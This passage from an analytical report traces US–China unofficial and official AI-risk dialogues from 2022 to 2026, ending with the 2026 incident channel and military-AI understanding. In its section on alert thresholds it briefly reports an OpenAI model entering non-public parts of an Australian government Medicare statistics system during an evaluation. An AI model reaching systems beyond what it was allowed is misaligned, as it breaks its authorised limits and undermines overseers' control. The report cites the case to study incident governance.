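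Chinese researchers had partly met the 2024 request by launching their safety network in February 2025, but the advice on institutes became awkward when Washington renamed its own AI Safety Institute that June, dropping the word "safety". The 2025 text does not mention the international network. It proposes "interoperable" evaluation methods, which would require less of either government than joining a common body or adopting uniform standards. For example, if a Chinese laboratory tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons, American evaluators should be able to understand the result and compare it with their own, even if the two countries had different rules about how to respond.

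The proposal on cyberattacks has the most detailed argument. In 2024 the delegates called it a "zero option", a term from the nuclear talks on intermediate-range missiles. They wrote that nuclear negotiations had shown that total bans are easier to verify than limits. The comparison works less well for malware, which is much easier to hide than a missile.

In the 2024 text, the Chinese delegates complained about American chip controls, sanctions on Chinese companies and the possible ban on TikTok. The Americans complained about limits on foreign ownership, censorship of American social media and new licences for exporting minerals. The 2025 text is more pessimistic about official contact between the governments on digital issues, calling it "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained", but the delegates were franker about their own countries. According to the National Committee,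 the Americans recognised that China's rare earth controls were hurting American chip and defence companies, and the Chinese acknowledged that the same controls could reduce China's market share. Both delegations thought a complete separation of the two economies would be "unbearable".

That candour is probably the best evidence that the dialogue worked as a channel during the trade war, because delegates who only wanted to defend their governments would not have conceded so much. The complaints about officials deserve less weight because they predate the tariffs. Both texts contain nearly the same sentence about experts finding agreement where officials under political pressure cannot. The delegates finished the 2025 text after the meeting, since it mentions a TikTok deal reached later, so they already knew about the truce when they wrote of their hopes for "breathing space".

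The delegates wanted Track II formally linked to official talks in 2026 and suggested a separate AI dialogue on commercial uses, model compatibility, and companies' safety practices. They also asked for easier conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors.

### The economists

The National Committee's economic dialogue met in New York from 20 to 25 July 2025, about ten weeks after the two governments cut their tariffs. The delegates discussed trade, the use of AI in financial systems, and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value). There is no sign that they discussed the risks of advanced AI systems.

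The group usually meets twice a year, but the National Committee lists only one round for 2025. The group did not meet between November 2024 and July 2025, whereas its first round of 2024 was in April. Tariffs may explain the missing spring round, but the group also went nine months without meeting in 2023, after travel had reopened and when there was no tariff fight.

A change in whom the economists met after their talks may matter more. After the April 2024 round, the Chinese delegation met officials from the departments of Commerce, Treasury and State, the National Economic Council and the Trade Representative's office. The account of July 2025 mentions a briefing for the National Committee's corporate members and visits to think tanks. The American delegation's meetings changed similarly. In November 2024 it visited China's central bank and finance ministry. In April 2026 it visited think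 tanks, an investment bank, the American embassy, a financial court, a Tesla factory and the Chinese headquarters of Starbucks. These summaries are short and may omit meetings. If they are complete, the economists kept talking to one another but lost much of their access to the officials who could use what they learned.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also has an economics dialogue that covers AI. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in it, told NPR that such talks give policymakers "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and likely reactions in different scenarios, but that they need some support from both governments to work. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange* describes two other Track II series, one on foreign policy and one on science and technology, which began early in the pandemic and run throughout the year. That schedule implies that they met in the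 spring of 2025, but CSIS gives no dates, places or participants, so this is weak evidence that anyone discussed AI in those weeks.

### Carnegie and Concordia AI

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, have written together about AI risk. Their most recent joint work, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), came out on 11 March 2025, a month before American tariffs reached their peak. It had sixteen authors, including two from Carnegie, two from Concordia AI, and one each from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The two lead authors worked at Oxford.

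The paper examines what the phrase used by the IDAIS scientists at Ditchley and Venice would mean in practice. A public good, such as a stable climate, is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

Blomquist and colleagues found three difficulties in applying this to AI. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the strongest systems may escape blame. Some safety research also makes systems more capable, so a country that shares its methods may be helping a rival. And safety rules could hold back poorer countries that need AI for development.

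The paper's most interesting point for Washington and Beijing concerns what economists call a "privileged group", an actor with enough at stake to provide a public good alone. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries as a result. But if each power acted by itself, the two might also race each other and undo some of the benefit. The paper offers a research agenda and recommends no policies. It also states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so its arguments cannot be read as a joint US–Chinese position, as a consensus statement can.

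*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* grew out of a July 2024 meeting of experts convened by Oxford and Carnegie. Li also lists it as joint work with Concordia AI. The 2025 paper does not mention a similar meeting, and most of the work on it must have been done before the tariff fight peaked.

Carnegie also runs dialogues. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, convenes Track II talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to Carnegie's page for Blomquist and colleagues, which gives no dates. The Carnegie dialogue with a known date took place on 15 October 2025, two weeks before the Busan truce, while the tariff dispute was unresolved. Carnegie experts met counterparts at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. CISS (2025) lists four topics, none of which was AI: the global trade system, the two countries' trade policies, India,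 and regional groupings such as BRICS.

### Universities

Direct talks between universities are harder to find than talks run by think tanks. CSIS and Peking University started an exchange during the earlier freeze. Kennedy and Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, visited each other's countries in 2022, and about a dozen scholars then met in Beijing and Washington in the second half of 2023. Much of their agenda was about restarting scholarly exchange, including travel limits, access to data and conditions for fieldwork. The latest dated event on CSIS's project page is from March 2024.

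Georgetown University and the University of Hong Kong held an online dialogue on 23 October 2025, a week before Trump and Xi met in Busan. The ten participants included Daniel Kritenbrink and Rush Doshi, both former American officials, Jia Qingguo of Peking University, and Kai-Fu Lee, the AI investor who had met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing the year before. *U.S. and Chinese Scholars Hold a Virtual Dialogue* (2025), published by Georgetown's Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue, reports a discussion of trade and security but does not mention AI. In May 2026 the two universities met in person in Hong Kong and added a scholars' dialogue to an exchange that had been mainly for students the year before, according to the initiative's *Georgetown Initiative Convenes Students and Scholars for Second Annual Dialogue* (2026).

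Other talks moved to a third country. On 5 December 2025 American and Chinese experts met in Vienna to discuss how the two countries might work together on AI and nuclear energy. A research centre at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, helped to organise the meeting (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, 2026). Vienna was chosen partly for convenience, because a symposium on the same subject was taking place there. Five days later Harvard, Peking University and the National University of Singapore opened a joint conference on AI, digital finance and geopolitics (Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, *Implications of a Rapidly Changing World*, 2026). This three-way conference was a looser form of contact than a bilateral dialogue.

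University talks moved online before the truce and were held in person after it. The truce may have made travel easier, but there are too few cases to prove it. Organisers also held meetings in Beijing both before and after the truce, including a December round on nuclear deterrence and AI run by the Grandview Institute with Inter Mediate, a British mediation group (CUSEF, 2025). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China People's Dialogue* brought thirteen Americans and twelve Chinese to Los Angeles in November 2025, with AI as one theme alongside higher education, pop culture and social media.

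Neysun Mahboubi, who runs a project on US–China relations at the University of Pennsylvania, still thought in 2026 that academic exchange between the two countries had declined in recent years, according to Beijing Review (2026).

### The Fudan workshop

On 10 March 2026, nearly twenty people met at Fudan University in Shanghai to discuss how to regulate the most advanced AI systems. A Fudan centre and a Tongji University centre organised the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Fynn Heide led the Safe AI Forum's delegation, and the hosts included Lu Chuanying of Tongji, who has also taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

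The sessions covered domestic regulation, international agreements and future collaboration. Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum suggested how China might regulate advanced AI, while Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University compared Chinese and American rules on AI companions, training and the labelling of AI-generated content. Megan Cansfield and Ben Norman, visiting researchers at the forum, argued that different kinds of risk need different kinds of agreement. Sabrina Shih, another visiting researcher, described how China and the United States could check each other's compliance through oversight, proofs and the infrastructure on which AI runs.

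*Global AI Governance Workshop* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" but does not specify them. Students attended, and the hosts published the speakers' names and summaries of their talks, so the workshop was closer to an academic seminar than a confidential dialogue. The centre also describes the visitors as "international", not American. Li presents the workshop as evidence that cooperation survived a political freeze. It took place while official AI talks had lapsed, but more than four months after the Busan truce, and it provides little evidence about the trade war.

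### The Asia Society's two-year gap

The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue is the closest of these exchanges to government and has the longest gap between rounds. The New York-based society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department set it up in 2023, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026). The second round was on 13 June 2024, a month after the Geneva talks on AI, and the third was on 25 August 2026. The 26 months between them include the whole 2025 tariff fight and nearly all of the lapse in official AI talks.

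About 40 people attended the third round. The Chinese delegation included scholars and staff from government departments and local governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes the Americans as figures from "strategic and business" circles and names no serving American official. The dialogue was therefore Track 1.5 mainly because of the Chinese delegation, and American participants could hear Chinese officials' views without any American officials present.

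AI was one of several areas of cooperation on the agenda at the last two rounds. CGTN (2024) reported that the others in June 2024 were the economy, trade, climate change and health. In 2026 Xinhua listed AI alongside trade, cultural ties, local government contacts, healthcare and food security, but not climate change. Neither report describes any proposals on AI. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and these readouts are written to sound harmonious.

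The Americans had access to senior officials in Beijing. The day before the dialogue, John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and Kevin Rudd, its president, met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026). Feng writes that American delegates also met Wang Huning, one of China's most senior leaders, and told him that the two countries should guard against AI risks.

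The timing suggests that this dialogue depends on official relations more than it substitutes for them. It resumed three months after Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks, and the participants described their task as carrying out what the leaders had agreed. Party officials could hardly have hosted such an event if Beijing had wanted to signal displeasure with Washington.

### Shanghai and Beijing, summer 2026

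Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that the talks were "very substantive" and that participants could discuss sensitive issues more candidly and felt no need to reach a consensus for publication. She heard a sense of "shared vulnerability" to the technology from both sides, despite the official quarrels over chip exports and over claims that Chinese laboratories had copied American models.

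Sacks's account helps explain why so few of these meetings produce a text, as the digital economy dialogue did. Delegates who have to agree on wording may also avoid some subjects. Without a text, neither outsiders nor most officials can tell what the delegates said. Sacks did not name the organisers, so the meetings she described cannot be matched with any of the dialogues above. They took place after the leaders had agreed to resume official talks.

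She also thought the usefulness of Track II was uncertain. That September, American AI companies had called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and the proposal was poorly received in China. Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a high level that they needed to work together on AI safety and on the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

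## The official AI talks of 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The next meeting that either government made public took place in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months later. The usual figure of two years for this gap counts only the time up to the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the leaders agreed to hold talks but did not begin them.

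### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, and their governments convened them six months later. The Chinese delegation came from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included Seth Center, the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

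Geopolitechs, a newsletter by a former international lawyer who had been attending expert meetings on AI governance, inferred from this difference that the two governments had different aims. Beijing had sent the people who manage relations with Washington, and seemed to see the talks much as it had seen climate talks, as a way to steady the wider relationship. Washington had sent people who work on technology and security, and wanted a specialist exchange about risk.

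The Americans also complained about the "misuse" of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the export controls on advanced chips. The two sides disagreed about who should write the rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and opposed standards set by a small circle of countries. The Americans did not endorse a central role for the UN and seemed to avoid the words "rules" and "standards".

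The meeting produced no joint statement and no project. Geopolitechs called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and described a calm conversation as success enough in the circumstances. That is fair for a first meeting, but by then the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already met nine times and agreed that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

However, experts in the unofficial meetings disagreed in much the same way as the officials. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI that helps people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and about American sanctions. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal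 and pass safety evaluations, while Congress had passed no comparable law. But the unofficial teams had more time to get past the opening complaints.

### Why no second round followed

Geopolitechs expected a second round, and in August 2024 Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan agreed to arrange one. It had not taken place when Biden left office five months later, and neither government has explained why.

The American election is the obvious explanation for the lack of a second round. If the Chinese foreign ministry valued the talks mainly for their effect on the relationship, it had little to gain from another session with an outgoing team. But Xi made the nuclear statement with Biden in Lima that November, after the election, so Beijing cannot have ruled out agreements on AI with a departing president. That statement, however, was a single sentence that the two leaders could adopt, whereas a second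 round needed delegations, an agenda and something to report afterwards.

The official AI dialogue lapsed in Trump's first year back because neither government raised the subject, though many people had expected a fresh start on AI safety talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as "relatively lukewarm" and reports that the real bargaining over AI was about chip exports and access to computing power, which China had also complained about in Geneva. Trade negotiators held five rounds of talks between May and October 2025, any of which could have included a session on AI risk.

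### The Beijing summit, May 2026

On 19 May 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China. The White House had made no formal announcement when Geopolitechs published its account, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both discussed the subject on television.

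Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". He also did not think the discussions would be taking place if China were ahead in the technology, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the plan was to write American best practices and values into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials had come to Geneva to argue against rules written by one group of countries, so the two governments had agreed to talk with quite different ideas of the talks' purpose.

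The immediate cause of the talks was probably the April release of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model had unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks and that concern rose at a high level in both capitals. Bessent mentioned Mythos by name when he explained the talks.

Two months after the summit, the governments had still announced few details. In that time, former American officials defended the idea of talking at all. Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July that Washington can learn through dialogue where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are. Without it, she said, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This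 candid argument for official talks would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say less in them.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks finally began as part of the trade negotiations. On Sunday 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for the eighth round of economic consultations, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They considered a communication channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation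 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Diplomats and national security staff ran the official AI talks in 2024, but the two countries' chief trade negotiators ran them in September 2026. A clear advantage of the new arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet every few months and kept meeting after the spring of 2025. However, it also ties AI safety to tariffs. If a trade dispute stops the consultations, as one did in April 2025, the AI talks could stop too, without either government announcing anything about AI.

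Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The agreement appeared in writing only afterwards, when the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night and the Chinese government published its own text on the 26th.

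Both governments reported a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government did not use the term, whether or not Xi agreed to it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence to exchange views on its risks and benefits, with "the next round" in November. That phrase suggests that Beijing counts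 the New York session as the first round.

The two names could cause trouble later. "Superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. If ordinary software shut down a port, an official who took the American name literally could argue that the arrangement didn't cover the accident, while one who read the Chinese text would think it clearly did. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams compiled their glossaries to expose such gaps before anyone signs an agreement.

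The Chinese statement was a single page and "light on details", according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thought the emphasis on working-level contact was an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally. By then, however, every advance on AI in 2026 had come at a leaders' summit or in the preparations for one.

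### Shenzhen, and the round promised for November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's public summary did not list the subjects Bessent mentioned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

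Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent presented an agreement on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. The broadest version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He then limited this to "major military actions", in which the technology should not be autonomous. Finally he said both countries agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

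These versions differ in what they allow. If an officer orders a drone swarm to attack and the drones choose their own targets, the attack complies with the narrowest version because a human launched it. It violates the broadest version because machines are making military decisions without human involvement. Every version goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear without an agreed text.

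The Chinese account is less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers all AI, civilian and military, and sets no rule for armies. Xi also described what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent described an agreement they had made. The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent may have been describing a part of the conversation that Beijing preferred to put in general terms. Until the Chinese government confirms the military point, it is safer to treat it as an American report of what the leaders said.

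There is no public sign that the dialogue held its November round. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the round. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an online event on 23 November, also treats the dialogue as work in progress. The governments may have met without announcing it, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised round. Bessent's remark about advancing the dialogue there is consistent with the second possibility.

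A conversation between presidents could not have covered the work planned for November, though. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), an article about the November agenda by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This person said that time was very short in September, so the governments would take up specific problems at the next session. These included what counts as a major risk and how quickly one government must inform the other. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

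The chip dispute went on throughout. In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained about US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten those restrictions, including on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

### What would set off an alert?

The incident channel is the most concrete part of what the governments agreed in 2026. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. Public statements do not specify who would staff it, what kind of incident would count, or what either government should do after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

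An incident in June 2026 shows why these gaps matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The model had gone where it should not have, but the known damage was small. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, whether Washington had to send an alert would have depended on whether officials set the threshold by damage or by the model's behaviour.

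Alerts could also come late, because the channel connects only the governments, and a company will normally learn of such an incident before its government does. Unless each country requires its developers to report promptly, the timing of an alert depends on when the company decides to tell its government. Governments also have reasons to delay, since an alert reveals what a laboratory's system can do and that the laboratory lost control of it.

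Meanwhile, the other government may detect the intrusion on its own and have to guess what it is. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes. LaRoche's model is Cold War crisis communication between Washington and Moscow. The comparison supports the need for a hotline but is less helpful as a guide to using one, because Soviet and American leaders usually knew whose missiles were in question. If an AI system is running on rented servers in a third country, finding out whose it is may take days.

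A mistake of this kind could also involve soldiers. Officials in a hurry would then need to know whether to send the warning through the AI channel or through the military crisis communications that the two governments agreed to strengthen in the same week. It is unclear which they should use.

Yuyuan Tantian published a practical list of four open questions: which events governments must report, how soon, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It also gave a reason for reporting that is unrelated to crises. Notifications create a record of cases, which people need to learn how the risks develop. The last question is the hardest, because neither government has any obvious way to penalise the other for staying silent except by withholding its own reports next time.

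Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust may hinder even that. Abiri wants them to move on to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's hopes for pre-release testing are similar, but exchanging best practices would not require companies to do anything.

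### Did the agenda come from unofficial talks?

Unofficial groups had discussed nearly everything on the 2026 agenda before officials did. The table lists each official subject with the closest earlier unofficial discussion and another source officials could have taken the idea from.

| Official subject in 2026 | Earlier unofficial discussion | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Opening new AI talks (May) | Digital economy text, October 2025 | The second round agreed in August 2024 |
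| Keeping models from non-state actors (May) | Brookings–Tsinghua round in Dubai, November 2025; IDAIS London statement, April 2026 | The release of Mythos, April 2026 |
| Alerts about incidents (September) | IDAIS Venice statement, September 2024 | Cold War crisis lines |
| Grading risks by severity (reported in October) | Brookings–Tsinghua round in Dubai, November 2025 | Existing regulation |
| Testing before release (November) | IDAIS Shanghai statement, July 2025; digital economy text, October 2025 | Government AI safety institutes |
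| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Brookings–Tsinghua positions, spring 2024; Sun Chenghao's proposal, June 2026 | The nuclear statement, November 2024 |

The unofficial groups had raised every subject the officials took up, but this is weak evidence of influence. By 2026 the groups had covered so much ground that officials could hardly have chosen a subject related to AI risk that none of them had raised. A distinctive detail that moved from an unofficial text into an official one would be stronger evidence. The Venice scientists had proposed safety cases, and the digital economy group had proposed evaluations whose results the other country could use, but the public accounts of what the governments agreed include nothing so specific.

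The unofficial proposals only loosely match the incident channel. The Venice signatories wanted incident reporting among national authorities in general, a wider and slower project than a direct line between Washington and Beijing. In a text published in December 2024, the Thailand group suggested common standards for investigating incidents. These would help with what happens after an alert, which the governments have left open. Officials did not need either text to think of a hotline.

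The military agreement resembles Sun's proposal more closely, since both extend the nuclear principle beyond nuclear weapons. But Sun's version would cover particular strategic weapons chosen by experts, whereas Bessent's versions refer to decisions and operations without naming any weapons. A government that already had the nuclear principle could also have extended it on its own.

Risk grading is the best candidate for a real connection between the Track II talks and the official dialogue. In Dubai in November 2025, the Brookings–Tsinghua experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers. Eleven months later, Yuyuan Tantian put common risk categories first among the tasks for the official dialogue, in an article based partly on conversations with core participants in the Track II talks. This is the only public account that links Track II participants to the official agenda. But the article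 came out a week after the Washington summit, so the participants may have been explaining the agenda rather than supplying it. The list is also the writer's own view of the realistic ways forward, although the financial website Wallstreetcn, which republished the article, presented it as the three core topics of the November dialogue.

Yuyuan Tantian also wanted AI governance to include more countries' voices. This item on the list clearly came from the Chinese government, whose delegation had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024.

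The unofficial organisers had access to officials. The National Committee, which heard Bessent's speech in November 2026, had sent both governments the digital economy group's 2025 request for talks on AI safety. Brookings held a discussion on practical ways to conduct the official dialogue in early October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and scheduled the November event on what should come next. But the October and November events followed the agreement they discussed. No official from either country has publicly credited an unofficial group with any part of the 2026 arrangements. When Bessent explained in May why the talks were necessary, he cited the power of the latest American models.

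In Bali, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had asked for more technical specialists in the official dialogue, but the governments put their trade negotiators in charge of it.

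## Why the unofficial talks kept going, and what obstructed them

Unofficial groups met during both breaks in official contact, but few met throughout. The table covers twelve series of talks over two periods. The first runs from Beijing's countermeasures of August 2022 to the Woodside summit of November 2023, and the second from the start of April 2025, when tariffs were close to their peak, to the Busan truce on 30 October.

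| Dialogue | August 2022 to November 2023 | April to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, AI and security | In person, September 2023; online working group, August and September; one round undated | No full round; some members met in person, September |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Not yet founded until October 2023, then in person | In person, July |
| National Committee, digital economy | Online, December 2022 and February 2023 | In person, October |
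| National Committee, economists | In person, from January 2023 | In person, July |
| National Committee, strategic security | Unknown | In person, October |
| Carnegie–Tsinghua | Unknown | Online, April; another meeting in October, form unknown |
| Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, AI | Unknown | Unknown; last known meeting online, February 2025 |
| INHR, military AI | Active, dates unknown | Unknown |
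| CSIS and Peking University, scholars | In person, second half of 2023 | Unknown |
| Asia Society, Track 1.5 | Founded in 2023, first date unknown | Did not meet |
| Peking University, North Pavilion Dialogue | Postponed from 2022 to 2023 | Unknown |
| Pentagon-funded nuclear talks | Had ended in 2019 | Had ended in 2019 |

Only two of the twelve dialogues have a published meeting date in the first year of the freeze. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs both, and neither is mainly about AI. Three more groups met in person in the second half of 2023. In early November, half a dozen senior retired American officers met Chinese counterparts in Beijing, a week before Biden met Xi, according to The Wire China (2024).

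The autumn of 2025 looks similar. Members of four of the twelve groups met in the five weeks before the truce. One of these meetings was a roundtable on military AI in New York on 25 September, which brought scholars from Tsinghua and Brookings together with officials from the United States, Britain and other countries (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Attends High-Level Discussion in New York*, 2025). Some of this timing is routine, since the digital economy group usually meets between October and December. But in both years the meetings clustered just before the leaders met, when official relations were already improving.

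One clear exception came on 3 April 2025, when tariffs were still climbing. The Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held an online dialogue with both sessions on AI, according to CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). Scott Singer of Carnegie explained how Americans were judging DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model had surprised them that January. The participants agreed that the two countries should coordinate more on safety standards. The chairs, Da Wei and Rick Waters, said that cooperation was still possible through industry dialogues, multilateral platforms and meetings in third countries, but did not mention direct talks between the two governments.

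### Testing the usual explanations

At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Xiao Qian, who helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gave three reasons for its survival. Both teams thought military AI was dangerous, both thought the two countries had to avoid misunderstanding each other about it, and the nuclear powers' joint glossary had shown that rivals could agree on sensitive terms. Xiao added that think tanks should do preparatory work while governments were not ready to talk. Edelman attributed the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and the deniability that unofficial talks give governments.

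These reasons probably explain why the dialogue exists, but they do not explain the timing of its meetings. AI was just as dangerous, and the talks just as deniable, in the months when the teams did not meet, but travel rules and official relations changed.

Deniability gives governments a reason to leave unofficial talks alone and sometimes to use them, and a government that uses them has little reason to obstruct them. The Wire China reported that Pentagon and White House officials asked the retired officers who went to Beijing in November 2023 to sound out their hosts.

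Personal ties matter too, but less than the convenors suggest. Chris Meserole thought friendships formed at the early meetings had carried the group through its online rounds. Since then, Colin Kahl has replaced John Allen as American leader and Meserole himself has left Brookings. On the Chinese side, Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom can attend each round. The digital economy dialogue has also changed its Chinese hosts. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, three Chinese organisations convened it with the committee in 2020. By 2024 the China-U.S. Green Fund had replaced them. A series seems able to survive the loss of its founders as long as an institution on each side keeps organising it.

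The effect of private money is easier to test, because one series did without it. The nuclear talks ended in 2019 when the Pentagon stopped paying, while the Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have supported the Brookings–Tsinghua teams through two changes of president. But private backing did not prevent a 26-month break in the dialogue between the Asia Society, a private organisation, and its Chinese partner, a department of the Communist Party.

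Meeting in third countries has also helped the talks continue. Only the first Brookings–Tsinghua round took place in Beijing. All eight later in-person rounds with a recorded location were in third countries, four of them in Munich, where the February security conference draws many of the same people. Americans then don't need a Chinese visa, and Chinese participants don't have to pass through US border control. Meeting in a third country was not essential, though, since the National Committee's groups met in New York, Guizhou and Beijing between July and October 2025.

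### Li's comparison with climate talks

The most developed explanation comes from Yaqi Li's 2026 essay for China Focus, which argues that climate cooperation depended on high-level sponsorship, such as the channel between the envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, and shrank when a president withdrew it. AI governance researchers, Li argues, needed no presidential support, diplomatic agreement or government budget, so Trump's hostility to international AI rules could not dismantle their work.

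Li's comparison is uneven because it sets official climate talks against unofficial AI talks. The climate envoys were talking again about 15 months after Beijing suspended their talks, while the official AI dialogue lapsed for 28 months, although Geopolitechs thought Beijing valued the two for much the same reason. To show that AI is an unusually resilient subject, Li would need the record of unofficial climate meetings in the same years, which the essay does not include.

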